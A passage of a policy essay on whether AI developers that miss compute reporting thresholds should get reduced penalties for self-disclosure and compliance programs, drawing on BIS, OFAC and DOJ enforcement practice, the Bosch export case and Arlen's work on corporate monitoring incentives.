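# Credit for self-disclosure and compliance programs in enforcing AI compute reporting

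## What would a compute reporting regime require, and how can a company break it?

A compute reporting regime is a law or rule that requires AI developers, cloud providers or chip exporters to tell a government about large training runs, computing clusters or customers. Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system, and regulators often measure it as a total number of arithmetic operations. Companies normally have to file once they reach a reporting threshold, which is a set amount of compute or some other measure. A company that files late, incorrectly or not at all commits a reporting violation, and the law needs a penalty for it.

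The difficult case is a company that discovers its own violation. Suppose a developer trains a model in the spring, and in December an engineer adding up the usage logs for another purpose discovers that the run passed the reporting threshold in May. The company never filed a report, and no regulator has asked about the run. Should the company pay a smaller penalty if it tells the government now than if the government had found the violation independently? American agencies that enforce export controls and sanctions generally do reduce penalties for companies that come forward, but those companies are usually disclosing a shipment or a payment. The developer would be disclosing its failure to report, and asking for credit for handing over, months late, information it already owed.

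### Who would report what

The most complete US reporting scheme for AI developers never got past a draft, but it gives a good idea of what the reports would contain. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that enforces export controls, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. That September, it proposed a standing rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

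Under the proposal, a company would email BIS each quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. It would do the same if it acquired a cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold would take just under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed, and perhaps a month at the speeds real training reaches. BIS would then send questions about the training, who held the model's weights (the numbers a network learns) and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. The company would have 30 days to answer.

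Cloud providers would report on their customers, because a developer can rent the machines it trains on. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers. The providers would also have to report dealings with foreigners that could lead to the training of a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity, as the law firm DWT (2024) explained.

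The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since November 19, requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Chips bound for companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt on condition that reports are filed. The exporter, reexporter or transferor must file them, according to a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because the exemption depends on the reports, an exporter who ships the chips but fails to file may have shipped without a required license, which is more serious than filing late.

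### The law in December 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, as a later presidential notice on govinfo confirms. BIS had not finalized its quarterly reporting requirement by then, and the reports never began. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the cloud rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

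The EU has the closest thing to a working compute report for developers. Its AI Act presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. This duty has applied since August 2025.

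American states use compute differently, to decide which developers a law covers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its heavier duties on those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law mostly requires safety documents and incident reports: a published safety framework, a public report when a developer releases a new model, and notice to the state of a critical safety incident within 15 days. It does not require developers to notify the state when a training run passes 10^26 operations.

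New York's RAISE Act, which follows much the same design, takes effect on January 1, 2027 and allows 72 hours for incident reports. The Paypers (2026) reported in *New York RAISE Act* that the state has opened registration for large developers. Registration brings New York a little closer to compute reporting, since developers must work out whether the law covers them before they know whether to register. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law centered on safety documents and incidents, also starts in 2027. It adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

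A developer that overlooks a threshold breaks different rules in different places. If it sells the model in Europe, it has failed to make a required notification. In California, it may have failed to publish a framework, though it doesn't have to disclose the compute figure itself. The November export rule depends on where chips go and who owns the buyer, so a training run of any size doesn't trigger that report.

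### Four ways to break the duty

A company can break the rule through an honest miscount. The BIS proposal counted one multiply-accumulate, the multiply-then-add step that makes up most of a neural network's arithmetic, as two operations. A team whose software logged each one as a single operation would record 6 × 10^25 operations for a run that took 1.2 × 10^26, and would see no reason to file.

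A late filing contains the right information but misses the deadline. Say a developer plans a run of 8 × 10^25 operations in April. By June the model is still improving, so the researchers decide to extend the run to 1.2 × 10^26. Under the BIS calendar, the company would have to give notice by July 15. If the researchers don't tell the legal department about the change until September, the company files the notice on October 15, a quarter late.

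An inaccurate report is filed on time but contains false or incomplete information. A developer might list the cluster it owns but omit the capacity it rents. A cloud provider might name a reseller as its customer when another company is training the model through that reseller. Some inaccurate reports are careless and some are lies, and a regulator can't always tell which from the report alone.

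A company can also break the rules deliberately, when managers know that a training run will exceed the reporting threshold and decide to hide it from the government. They might record the last stretch of training as a separate project so that each part stays under the threshold, or tell staff to keep the total compute out of written documents.

An honest miscount and deliberate concealment can look the same to an agency, because in both cases it receives no report. The difference is what people at the company knew, and the evidence of that is in the company's own logs and messages. An honest miscount can also become concealment. The developer in the example made an honest miscount in May, but once the engineer has done the sum in December and told a manager, each further week of silence looks more like concealment. Any discount for coming forward has to persuade that manager to report during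 those weeks.

### Why companies will miscount

Developers rarely record a training run's total compute in one place. A developer may start a run on its own cluster, move it to a rented one and restart it after a failure, with each site keeping separate logs. The rules for adding sites together also vary. The Federal Register proposal counted machines as one cluster only if they were connected by networking faster than 300 gigabits per second.

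The November 2026 rule draws the boundary more broadly. It requires a license for chips going to data centers that supply significant compute to companies headquartered in China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau, and it counts "linked data centers" that share resources and balance workloads as one. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a US measure of chip speed, which about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether the rule might combine them, and lists the aggregation method among the key issues for public comment. If export lawyers think the method needs clarifying, a data center's operations team can easily misapply it.

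BIS defined training to include fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main "pretraining" run. But the proposed threshold applied to a single "training run", and the definition leaves room for argument over whether pretraining of 9 × 10^25 operations followed by fine-tuning of 2 × 10^25 is one run above the threshold or two runs below it. California and the EU add the stages together, which is clearer. Under their rules, though, a model can cross the threshold well after its developer considers it trained, when a different team gives it another round of reinforcement learning.

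Forecasts are even less reliable. A notice due on April 15 under the BIS proposal would have covered everything planned until October 15, and research plans usually change within six months. Even a cluster's rated speed depends on the number format used to measure it. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. The proposal didn't name a format, so two careful companies with identical hardware could have disagreed about whether they had to report it.

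### Why a missing report is hard to detect

Under the procedure BIS designed in 2024, the company would have had to act first. BIS would have sent questions only after a company notified it, and its demands for corrections, which gave companies 14 days to comply, applied to filings it already had. A company that had reported once would have had to file for seven more quarters, even with nothing to report, so BIS could have noticed a missed filing. But if a company crossed the threshold for the first time and didn't report, its silence would have looked the same as that of a company that trained no models.

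Outsiders could not have helped much to catch unreported training runs. The Defense Production Act, the law behind the proposal, bars publication of the information BIS collects unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defense. A rival or a journalist who knew about a run would have had no public list showing whether the company had reported it.

The field is small enough that an agency could write to every company likely to be covered. BIS estimated in 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and it did something close to that with its January 2024 survey. Large data centers are also hard to hide. But outsiders can see a data center's capacity, not how it is used. A cluster rated at 10^20 operations per second and running at 40 percent of that speed performs about 10^26 operations in a month,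 whether it is training one very large model, training two models of half the size, or answering users' questions. The developer's logs are the best record of which of these it was doing.

Reports from third parties would be the natural check on a company's own reports, but so far they cover little. The cloud proposal covered only foreign customers, and a developer that owns its cluster has no cloud provider to report on it. BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud falls outside its export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position and requires data centers to investigate their customers and those customers' owners. Those checks should leave records that BIS can later compare with what others report, though mostly for data centers abroad.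 In Europe, the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk even if nobody has notified it, but it has to learn of the model first.

The detection probability is the chance that an agency finds a violation the company has not disclosed. Few compute reports have come due, so there is no track record to estimate it from. It is probably highest for famous companies' flagship models, whose training compute outsiders try to estimate, and much lower for models that a company trains and uses only in-house.

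### Credit for disclosure and credit for compliance

Self-disclosure credit is a lower penalty for a company that reports its own violation. In a voluntary self-disclosure (VSD), the company tells the enforcing agency about the violation before the agency learns of it, under conditions the agency sets. The company must usually report quickly, give a full account and cooperate afterwards. The agency gives up part of the penalty and gains a case that it might never have found. If the developer in the example only emailed its overdue notice in December, that would not be a VSD. The developer would also have to admit that the notice was seven months late, explain how that happened and say whether other runs are missing.

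Compliance-program credit rewards what a company did before anything went wrong. A compliance program is the staff, procedures, records and audits a company uses to try to obey a rule and catch its own breaches. For compute, it might consist of a meter that totals operations across every cluster, a named person who watches the total, and a rule that nobody extends a run past 80 percent of the threshold without telling that person. A company with such a program can ask for a lower penalty even when the agency found the violation first, by arguing that it took reasonable care and the violation happened anyway. US agencies generally give less credit for this than for self-disclosure. A company can sometimes claim both kinds of credit. If the engineer who added up the logs in December had been doing a scheduled audit, the disclosure would have come from the compliance program.

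## How do BIS, OFAC and the Justice Department reduce penalties for self-disclosure?

A company that ships a controlled product to the wrong buyer can face three federal authorities at once. BIS enforces export rules, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces economic sanctions. Both can impose civil penalties without proving that anyone meant to break the law. The Justice Department (DOJ) brings criminal cases and generally has to prove that the company acted willfully. If the company discloses the violation itself, OFAC and BIS cut the starting figure for its penalty by at least half, and DOJ may drop the case.

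BIS and OFAC both set civil penalties by calculating a base penalty and then adjusting it up or down. The base penalty depends on the transaction value, the statutory maximum and whether the case is egregious. The transaction value is what the goods or the payment were worth. The statutory maximum is the highest penalty the law allows for one violation. Under both agencies' main statutes, it is twice the transaction value or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. After the January 2025 inflation adjustment, the fixed sum was $377,700 for OFAC and $374,474 for BIS. An egregious case is an especially serious one, usually because the conduct was willful or reckless or did grave harm.

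### OFAC

OFAC (2009) adopted its enforcement guidelines two years after Congress sharply raised the maximum penalties for sanctions violations. The guidelines set four base penalties, shown here with the 2025 dollar limits per violation.

| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed | Half the transaction value, up to $188,850 | Half the statutory maximum |
| Company did not disclose | A scheduled amount, up to $377,700 | The statutory maximum |

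The scheduled amounts come from a list of brackets that round up the value of the transaction. A prohibited payment of $60,000 falls in the bracket from $50,000 to $100,000, so the base penalty is $100,000 if OFAC finds the violation and $30,000 if the company discloses it, a saving of 70 percent. This rounding is why OFAC describes its discount as "at least" 50 percent. For large transactions, the cap matters more than the discount. If a company carelessly handles a prohibited payment of $20 million and then discloses it, the base penalty is $188,850, less than 1 percent of the payment.

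OFAC then generally reduces the base penalty by up to 25 percent for a first violation. A company that did not make a VSD can still get 25 to 40 percent off for substantial cooperation, for example by giving OFAC a full account of a violation that someone else reported.

That cooperation credit narrows the advantage of disclosing, and the larger the credit, the less reason a company has to come forward first. For an egregious violation worth $10 million, the base penalty is $20 million if OFAC finds it and $10 million if the company discloses it. A company that OFAC catches can bring the $20 million down to between $12 million and $15 million by cooperating well. That is $2 million to $5 million more than it would have paid by disclosing, but by keeping quiet it had some chance of never being caught. The real gap is probably wider, because OFAC can also lower a disclosing company's penalty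 for its cooperation.

OFAC refuses disclosure credit when a third party has to report the same violation and does so. For example, a bank that blocks or rejects a payment under the sanctions rules must tell OFAC. If the company behind the payment discloses the violation the day before the bank's report arrives, that still doesn't count as a voluntary self-disclosure. Banks, exporters and securities firms each objected that the exclusion would hit their own industry. OFAC answered that the credit exists to bring in violations it would not otherwise have learned about, and that it had no practical way to judge whether a company was disclosing in good faith. It did agree to count the company's disclosure if the bank fails to report.

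### BIS

Until September 2024, BIS used much the same formula as OFAC, with similar caps. A company that disclosed a non-egregious violation worth $100 million faced a base penalty of $125,000. If BIS found the violation itself, the cap was $250,000. BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) explains that BIS removed the caps because it considered these sums too small to deter violations or to persuade companies to invest in compliance. A company that discloses the same $100 million violation can now face a base penalty of up to $50 million.

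| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed | Up to half the transaction value | Up to half the statutory maximum |
| Company did not disclose | Up to the transaction value | Up to the statutory maximum |

BIS has more discretion than OFAC because each of its four penalty figures is a ceiling. For a $10 million sale, the ceiling for a violation that isn't egregious is $5 million if the company disclosed it and $10 million if it didn't. For an egregious violation, the ceilings are $10 million and $20 million. A company that willfully broke the rules and disclosed it therefore faces the same ceiling as one that broke them carelessly and did not disclose it.

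BIS doesn't fine every company that breaks a rule. It can close a case without action, send a warning letter, or impose a non-monetary penalty, which is an export ban that BIS suspends as long as the company meets conditions such as staff training. If BIS wants a fine, the director of its Office of Export Enforcement decides whether the case is egregious. The director looks mainly at whether the company acted willfully or recklessly, what its managers knew, and how much it harmed the aims of the controls.

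The enforcement office then raises or lowers the base penalty for aggravating and mitigating factors. It no longer assigns percentages to these factors, because companies had begun to treat the old percentages as entitlements. Mitigating factors include exceptional cooperation, prompt repairs to the company's controls, and evidence that BIS would probably have granted a license if the company had applied. The final penalty can't exceed the statutory maximum.

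To earn the credit for disclosing a significant violation, a company has to notify BIS as soon as possible after finding it. An email with a short description is enough. The company then has 180 days to investigate and submit a full narrative of what happened, who was involved and what the goods were worth, with supporting documents and a signed certification that the account is true. BIS recommends that the review go back five years, and it gives no credit for violations the company leaves out.

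If the narrative arrives on time, BIS treats the whole disclosure as having been made on the date of the first email. That date can decide whether the company gets credit, because a disclosure doesn't qualify once a US agency has learned much the same facts from another source and begun an inquiry. A company that knows it has a problem but not how large it is can therefore secure the earlier date with a one-paragraph email and work out the extent afterwards. A company that misses the 180-day deadline without an extension may lose some or all of the credit.

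Minor or technical violations, which involve no aggravating factors, go through a faster process. The company sends an abbreviated account and can combine a quarter's violations into one submission. BIS generally answers within 60 days with a warning letter or a notice of no action. Its examples of minor violations include immaterial errors in the export data that companies file with the government, and records lost to a flood or a computer virus. Of the violations BIS handles, those filing errors are the most similar to a miscounted training run, and a company that discloses one can expect to pay nothing.

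BIS's larger penalties would be hard to apply to a compute report because they are based on a transaction's value. When BIS can't establish that value, it may use the market value of the items or the economic benefit to the company. A developer that files its notice seven months late hasn't sold anything and may have gained little from the delay, so "up to the transaction value" could come to almost nothing. BIS would reach the statute's fixed sum, about $374,000, only in an egregious case. Saving half of that by self-disclosing is a trivial reward for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

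BIS does not appear to have changed the formula since 2024, apart from the inflation adjustment, but it has been collecting more in penalties. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in September that export-control penalties were rising and that pending legislation could raise fines further (*Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, 2026). If Congress raised the statutory maximum, an egregious violator would also save more by disclosing, since BIS would be halving a larger amount.

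### When silence makes the penalty worse

A company that found a violation and didn't report it to BIS used to lose only the penalty reduction for self-disclosure. BIS's guidelines included a note that failing to file a voluntary self-disclosure did not amount to concealment. In April 2023, BIS announced that it would start counting deliberate nondisclosure against a company. The September 2024 rule put that policy into the regulations and deleted the note.

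The aggravating factor applies when a firm uncovers a significant apparent violation of its own and chooses not to file a VSD. It doesn't cover minor or technical violations, or violations the firm never noticed. BIS reasoned that a decision to stay silent is evidence of how seriously the company takes the rules, and that silence can add to the harm because the government can't limit the damage from a shipment it doesn't know about.

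Suppose a company carelessly makes a $10 million sale without a license. If it discloses the sale, the base penalty is at most $5 million. If BIS finds the sale and nobody at the company had noticed the problem, the base penalty is at most $10 million. But if BIS finds messages in which managers discussed the violation and decided not to disclose it, it can raise the penalty above $10 million, towards the $20 million maximum. It can also bring charges in a case that it would otherwise have closed with a warning letter. BIS has not said how large the increase would be, so a company's lawyers can warn that staying silent will make things worse, but not by how much.

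Under a compute regime with BIS's rule, the email that the developer's engineer sends a manager after adding up the logs in December would become evidence against the company. The manager would therefore have a reason to act on it quickly.

To treat deliberate nondisclosure as an aggravating factor, BIS has to show that the firm uncovered the violation. A company that never adds up its logs can't deliberately withhold the total. It may have been reckless, which is a separate aggravating factor, but recklessness is usually harder to prove than knowledge recorded in an email. On its own, the nondisclosure factor gives companies a reason not to look for violations. BIS tries to offset this by crediting compliance programs that uncover problems, and it marks a program down if the company found a significant violation and didn't disclose it.

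BIS inserted the new factor as Factor D in its list and moved "individual characteristics" down to E. However, the passage on egregious cases still gives substantial weight to Factor D and calls it "individual characteristics". It is therefore unclear how much deliberate silence should count when the director decides whether a case is egregious, a decision that can double the base penalty.

### The Justice Department

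DOJ's rewards can be larger than BIS's or OFAC's, because a company that qualifies avoids prosecution. On March 10, 2026, the department adopted a single policy for all corporate crime except antitrust, which has its own leniency program. According to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*, it closely resembles the policy that DOJ's Criminal Division issued in May 2025. DOJ's summary, *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, divides the possible outcomes into three parts.

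Under Part I, prosecutors will decline to charge a company (a "declination") if it disclosed voluntarily, cooperated fully, and promptly fixed what went wrong, and there are no aggravating circumstances. The company pays no criminal fine, but it must give up its profit from the violation (disgorgement) and compensate any victims. If there are aggravating circumstances, a declination is still possible but not guaranteed.

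Davis Polk's *DOJ announces self-disclosure policy for all criminal cases* (2026) lists the conditions for a disclosure to count as voluntary. The company must report in good faith, to the right part of DOJ, reasonably soon after learning of the misconduct. DOJ must not already know about the misconduct, and there must be no imminent threat that it will come out. The company must have had no existing duty to disclose it to DOJ. The aggravating circumstances are the seriousness of the offense, how egregious or widespread the misconduct was, how much harm it did, and whether the company is a repeat offender. The involvement of senior executives no longer counts as one, so a company whose chief executive took part in the violation can still qualify.

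DOJ relaxes its timing rules when there is a whistleblower. If an employee reports the misconduct inside the company, to DOJ, or both, the company can still earn a declination by disclosing as soon as reasonably practicable and within 120 days of receiving the employee's report. If a researcher tells an AI developer's legal department on December 10 that managers hid a training run, and emails DOJ the same evening, the company has until April 9 at the latest to disclose. A company that takes an internal complaint seriously therefore doesn't lose its chance at a declination because the employee got to the government first. The exception also means that DOJ gives up its fine in some cases it already knows about.

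Part II covers companies that cooperated and fixed the problem but missed a declination, either because of aggravating circumstances or because their disclosure was a "near miss." A near miss is a report made in good faith that doesn't meet DOJ's definition of a voluntary disclosure. According to McDermott's *DOJ incentivizes corporate self-disclosures in first uniform policy*, a report can fall short if DOJ already knew, or if the company had an existing duty to disclose or waited too long. These companies normally get a non-prosecution agreement, a contract in which prosecutors agree not to bring charges if the company keeps certain promises. It lasts less than three years and doesn't require an outside monitor. DOJ also takes 50 to 75 percent off the low end of the fine range under the US Sentencing Guidelines. If that range ran from $10 million to $20 million, the company would pay between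 $2.5 million and $5 million.

Everyone else falls under Part III, where prosecutors choose the form of the settlement, its length and the fine, but can't cut the fine by more than 50 percent. A company that doesn't disclose a violation before DOJ finds it can expect to fall under this part. In the same example, it would pay at least $5 million even if prosecutors started from the low end of the fine range, and it might have to plead guilty.

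On March 30, the department's National Security Division, which handles criminal export-control and sanctions cases, confirmed that the policy covers those cases, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions*. Cleary Gottlieb's *NSD Flags Its Role as the Front Door* (2026) reports that the division also told companies to send these disclosures directly to it. A company that emails only BIS may therefore get its civil discount but lose its declination. The new policy is more generous than the division's old one, which offered companies that met its conditions a presumption of a non-prosecution agreement, as Corporate Compliance Insights' *Bosch Case Provides First Glimpse* notes.

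The division reached its first near-miss agreement on October 27, 2026, with the networking company Extreme Networks, over sales to a Russian weapons manufacturer. The company had investigated in good faith, but it disclosed the sales when press coverage was imminent, which was too late for a declination. It agreed to pay a fine of $487,860.92 and to forfeit the same amount, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026). A company that receives a declination still has to give up its gains, so Extreme Networks would probably have owed the forfeiture anyway, and disclosing late probably doubled the total it owed.

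### The Bosch case

The best recent example of the civil and criminal systems working together is the June 2026 settlement with Robert Bosch GmbH, the German engineering company. The case began with a misunderstanding of a new rule. In August 2020, BIS extended its controls to many foreign-made goods bound for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, if they were made using American-designed equipment. A Bosch compliance employee in Germany confused this rule with an older test based on how much American content a product contains. On August 25, the employee told managers at Bosch Sensortec, a subsidiary that makes motion and pressure sensors for phones and cars, that the new rule didn't affect them.

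BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) describes several chances Bosch had to correct the mistake over the next four years. In September 2020, a contractor that assembled Bosch's chips wrote to explain the rule and warned that it might prohibit sales to Huawei. Two days later, a compliance employee in the United States sent a questionnaire that would probably have exposed the problem. There was a global chip shortage at the time, and a senior manager at the subsidiary asked to be excused, writing, "I am looking for every minute I can spare the team".

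In February 2021, another compliance employee in Germany correctly advised that goods made on one supplier's machines must not go to Huawei. The manager sent the factory the old email, and staff there relied on it. In 2023, a prospective supplier cited the rule and told Bosch about the $300 million penalty BIS had imposed on Seagate for selling to Huawei. The head of the subsidiary concluded that the supplier was unsuitable.

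Between September 2020 and September 2024, the Bosch subsidiary Bosch Sensortec made 103 unlicensed sales of sensors. Another subsidiary, ETAS, made six unlicensed sales of automotive software after compliance staff wrongly advised that the rule covered only physical goods. These sales totaled $72,369,361. Bosch had more than 400,000 employees and about $90 billion in annual revenue, but for most of this period its American export-control team consisted mainly of two people, one of whom worked on export controls only part-time.

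Bosch disclosed the violations to BIS and DOJ before finishing its own investigation. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Bosch Declination Offers First Look at National Security Division’s Application* (2026) treats this as a sign that DOJ wants to hear from companies before they have all the facts. BIS imposed a penalty of $36,184,680, half the value of the exports (Holland & Knight, 2026).

The penalty for a disclosed violation that isn't egregious can be at most half the transaction value. BIS most likely put Bosch in that category and gave it no further reduction. It may instead have considered the case egregious, with a ceiling of $72.4 million, and settled on half of that. Without the disclosure, the ceiling would have been $72.4 million in a non-egregious case and about $144.7 million, twice the sales, in an egregious one. The disclosure may therefore have saved Bosch $36 million, and perhaps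 much more if it also helped persuade BIS not to treat the case as egregious.

The case also shows the effect of BIS removing its penalty caps. The old guidelines would have capped the base penalty for 109 disclosed, non-egregious violations at $125,000 each, or $13.6 million in total. Bosch made almost all of its sales while those guidelines were in force, but paid more than two and a half times that amount. A company that calculates its discount before deciding whether to disclose is relying on a formula that BIS can change before the case settles.

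DOJ could have pursued a criminal case, but it granted a declination under Part I. In its letter to Bosch's lawyers, DOJ (2026) cited the company's timely disclosure, its cooperation, its corrective steps, which included adding 66 employees to its trade compliance organization, and the penalty BIS was about to impose. DOJ forwent a fine partly because another agency was collecting a large one, so a compute reporting regime with weak civil penalties would give prosecutors less reason to do the same.

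DOJ said in *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* that there were no aggravating circumstances, which is a lenient view of four years of ignored warnings. David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, said in the agency's release that Bosch had had several opportunities to avoid the violations (BIS 2026).

The declination is weaker evidence of DOJ's generosity than it looks. Bosch maintained that its mistakes weren't willful, and export violations are crimes only if they're willful. DOJ agreed to close the case without investigating further, so it may have given up a prosecution it would have struggled to win. It hasn't yet shown that it will decline to charge a company that admits breaking the export rules on purpose. The letter also leaves DOJ free to prosecute individuals, and to reopen the case if new information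 changes its assessment.

Bosch owed $36,184,680 in total, the same amount as the BIS penalty alone, because BIS and DOJ each gave credit for money paid to the other. DOJ required Bosch to give up its pre-tax profit on the sales, $11,430,098, which would have brought the combined total to $47.6 million without those credits. DOJ counted $7,829,069 of the payment to BIS towards this disgorgement, which left $3,601,029 to pay. BIS suspended the same amount of its own penalty until Bosch had paid it to DOJ. Bosch therefore owed $32,583,651 to the Commerce Department and $3,601,029 under the criminal settlement with DOJ.

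Bosch paid a penalty of a little over three times its profit on the sales, or about 0.04 percent of the whole company's annual revenue.

### One sale under all three systems

Suppose a company makes one sale of equipment for $2 million, with a profit of $400,000, to a buyer restricted by both BIS and OFAC. The statutory maximum at each agency is then $4 million, twice the value of the sale. In the table, a careless violation counts as non-egregious and a willful one as egregious, and the criminal fine range is assumed to start at $1.2 million. The OFAC and BIS figures are base penalties, and the only adjustment included is OFAC's reduction for cooperation. The columns shouldn't be added, because the agencies may credit each other's penalties, as they did for Bosch.

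| What happened | OFAC | BIS | DOJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless; company discloses first | $188,850 | Up to $1 million | No crime without willfulness |
| Careless; agencies find it | $377,700, or about $227,000 to $283,000 with substantial cooperation | Up to $2 million | No crime without willfulness |
| Willful; company discloses first | $2 million | Up to $2 million | Declination if there are no aggravating circumstances; company gives up the $400,000 profit |
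| Willful; company reports in good faith after the agencies already know, then cooperates | $2.4 million to $3 million | Up to $4 million, less an unspecified amount for cooperation | Non-prosecution agreement; fine of $300,000 to $600,000, plus the $400,000 profit |
| Willful; agencies find it and company does not cooperate | $4 million | Up to $4 million, with silence as an aggravating factor | Prosecutors' discretion; fine of at least $600,000, plus the $400,000 profit |

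## Should a good compliance program lower the penalty, and who can judge it?

Suppose two AI developers each fail to report a training run. One has metered its compute for two years, but the meter missed a rented cluster. The other measured nothing until it installed a meter, a month after its lawyers discovered the missing report. Both will cite their compliance programs in asking for a lower penalty, and under current American practice both can get one.

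The developer with the old meter took care before it was in trouble, and the meter may have prevented violations that nobody will ever hear about. The new meter only makes future violations less likely, which an agency also has good reason to encourage. But if both developers get the same reduction, few companies will pay $2 million a year for a meter before their first violation, because it is cheaper to wait and buy one afterward.

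### How the agencies count a program

Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), federal prosecutors look at a company's program as it stood at the time of the offense and as it stands when they decide whether to bring charges, including any repairs in between. They ask whether the program is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith and gives the people who run it enough money and authority, and whether it works in practice. A developer with a well-designed meter covering every cluster could still fall short on the second question if the engineer who watches it has no power to pause a run, or on the third if nobody answers the meter's alerts for a month.

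DOJ has recently put more weight on how companies fund compliance and manage AI. The head of its Criminal Division, A. Tysen Duva, told a conference in October that boards and executives must approve ample resources for compliance, according to Appel (2026), in *ECI-CW TPRM 2026*. The 2024 revision of DOJ's corporate compliance guidance added questions about how companies manage the risks of AI, according to an official's speech in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance*. DOJ has now issued guidance on compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use advanced AI, according to Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect* (2026). Prosecutors would probably use this guidance if a developer deliberately hid a training run.

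To qualify for a declination, a company has to fix its compliance failures, as AGG's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* notes, but it doesn't need to have had a compliance program when the offense took place. Bosch added 66 compliance employees as part of fixing its failures.

*A Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments* (2019) lists five components that OFAC expects in a sanctions program: management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training. OFAC had already confirmed in its 2009 guidelines that it would consider whether a company's program was adequate, after six of the eleven groups that commented worried that it was moving away from risk-based compliance. OFAC treats corrective action as a separate factor.

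OFAC sets no percentage reduction for a good compliance program, but under the 2019 framework it may consider the program when deciding whether a case is egregious. For an undisclosed violation worth $10 million, the base penalty is $20 million if the case is egregious and $377,700 if it isn't, a much larger difference than any later adjustment makes.

BIS counts a program that existed at the time of the violation as a "general factor", which can raise or lower the penalty. It considers whether the program suited the company's risks and whether it uncovered the problem and so prevented further violations. Corrective steps taken afterward, including starting a program from nothing, are a mitigating factor and can only lower the penalty. A company with a mediocre old program therefore takes some risk in presenting it to BIS. A company that had none can present a new program as a corrective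 step, though BIS can still count the earlier absence against it. BIS has not published how much an existing program or later corrective steps change the penalty. The compliance program is also not among the factors to which BIS generally gives substantial weight when deciding whether a case is egregious.

Until September 2024, BIS sometimes suspended part of a penalty and let the company spend some of that money on compliance, such as new screening software. BIS ended the practice because it believes companies should pay for adequate compliance themselves and generally shouldn't expect to deduct the cost from a penalty for past misconduct. It still counts improvements to a company's compliance program in the company's favor, and it can make training or an outside audit a condition of a settlement.

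### Why a company might prefer not to look

The best argument for crediting programs comes from the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen, in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). When a company monitors its employees, it deters some of them from breaking the law. But it also produces evidence of the violations that still happen, which the government can use against the company. If the second effect is larger, monitoring raises the company's expected penalties, and a company that cares only about money will do less of it.

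Some made-up numbers show how this could happen with compute. Say a developer that doesn't meter its compute will miss four reports in ten years. The agency finds one missed report in ten and charges $10 million for each one it finds, so the developer expects to pay $4 million. A meter would cut the missed reports to two. But it would also leave a record of both that more employees would see, raising the chance that the agency finds each one to one in two. The developer would then expect to pay $10 million in penalties, plus the cost of the meter, even though it had halved its violations.

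A 50 percent reduction for having a meter would lower the expected penalties to $5 million, which is still more than the developer would expect to pay without the meter. The meter would save the developer money only if the reduction exceeded 60 percent. This threshold depends on the numbers in the example, and if the meter prevented nearly every violation, the developer would want it even without credit. Arlen's argument is strongest where monitoring is better at recording violations than at preventing them.

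Arlen and Reinier Kraakman developed the idea in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). They proposed reducing penalties separately for monitoring, reporting and cooperating, so that a company has a reason to do each. A single reduction for disclosure gives a company little reason to install the meter, because it can't disclose what it has not found.

An agency can also respond more strongly to deliberate ignorance, as BIS does when a company sets up a business process in order to keep itself from knowing about a violation. This would cover a developer that told each site to delete its logs so that nobody could add them up. It would be harder to apply to a developer that simply neglected to build a meter.

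A compute law could go further and require companies to keep the log. A company without one would then be breaking the law even if it never crossed the reporting threshold, and an inspector could establish that in an afternoon. This would weaken Arlen's case for lowering the penalty for companies that have a basic meter, since not counting compute would no longer be legal. The case for crediting measures beyond the legal minimum, such as an audit that looks for mislabeled runs, would remain.

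### Programs built for show

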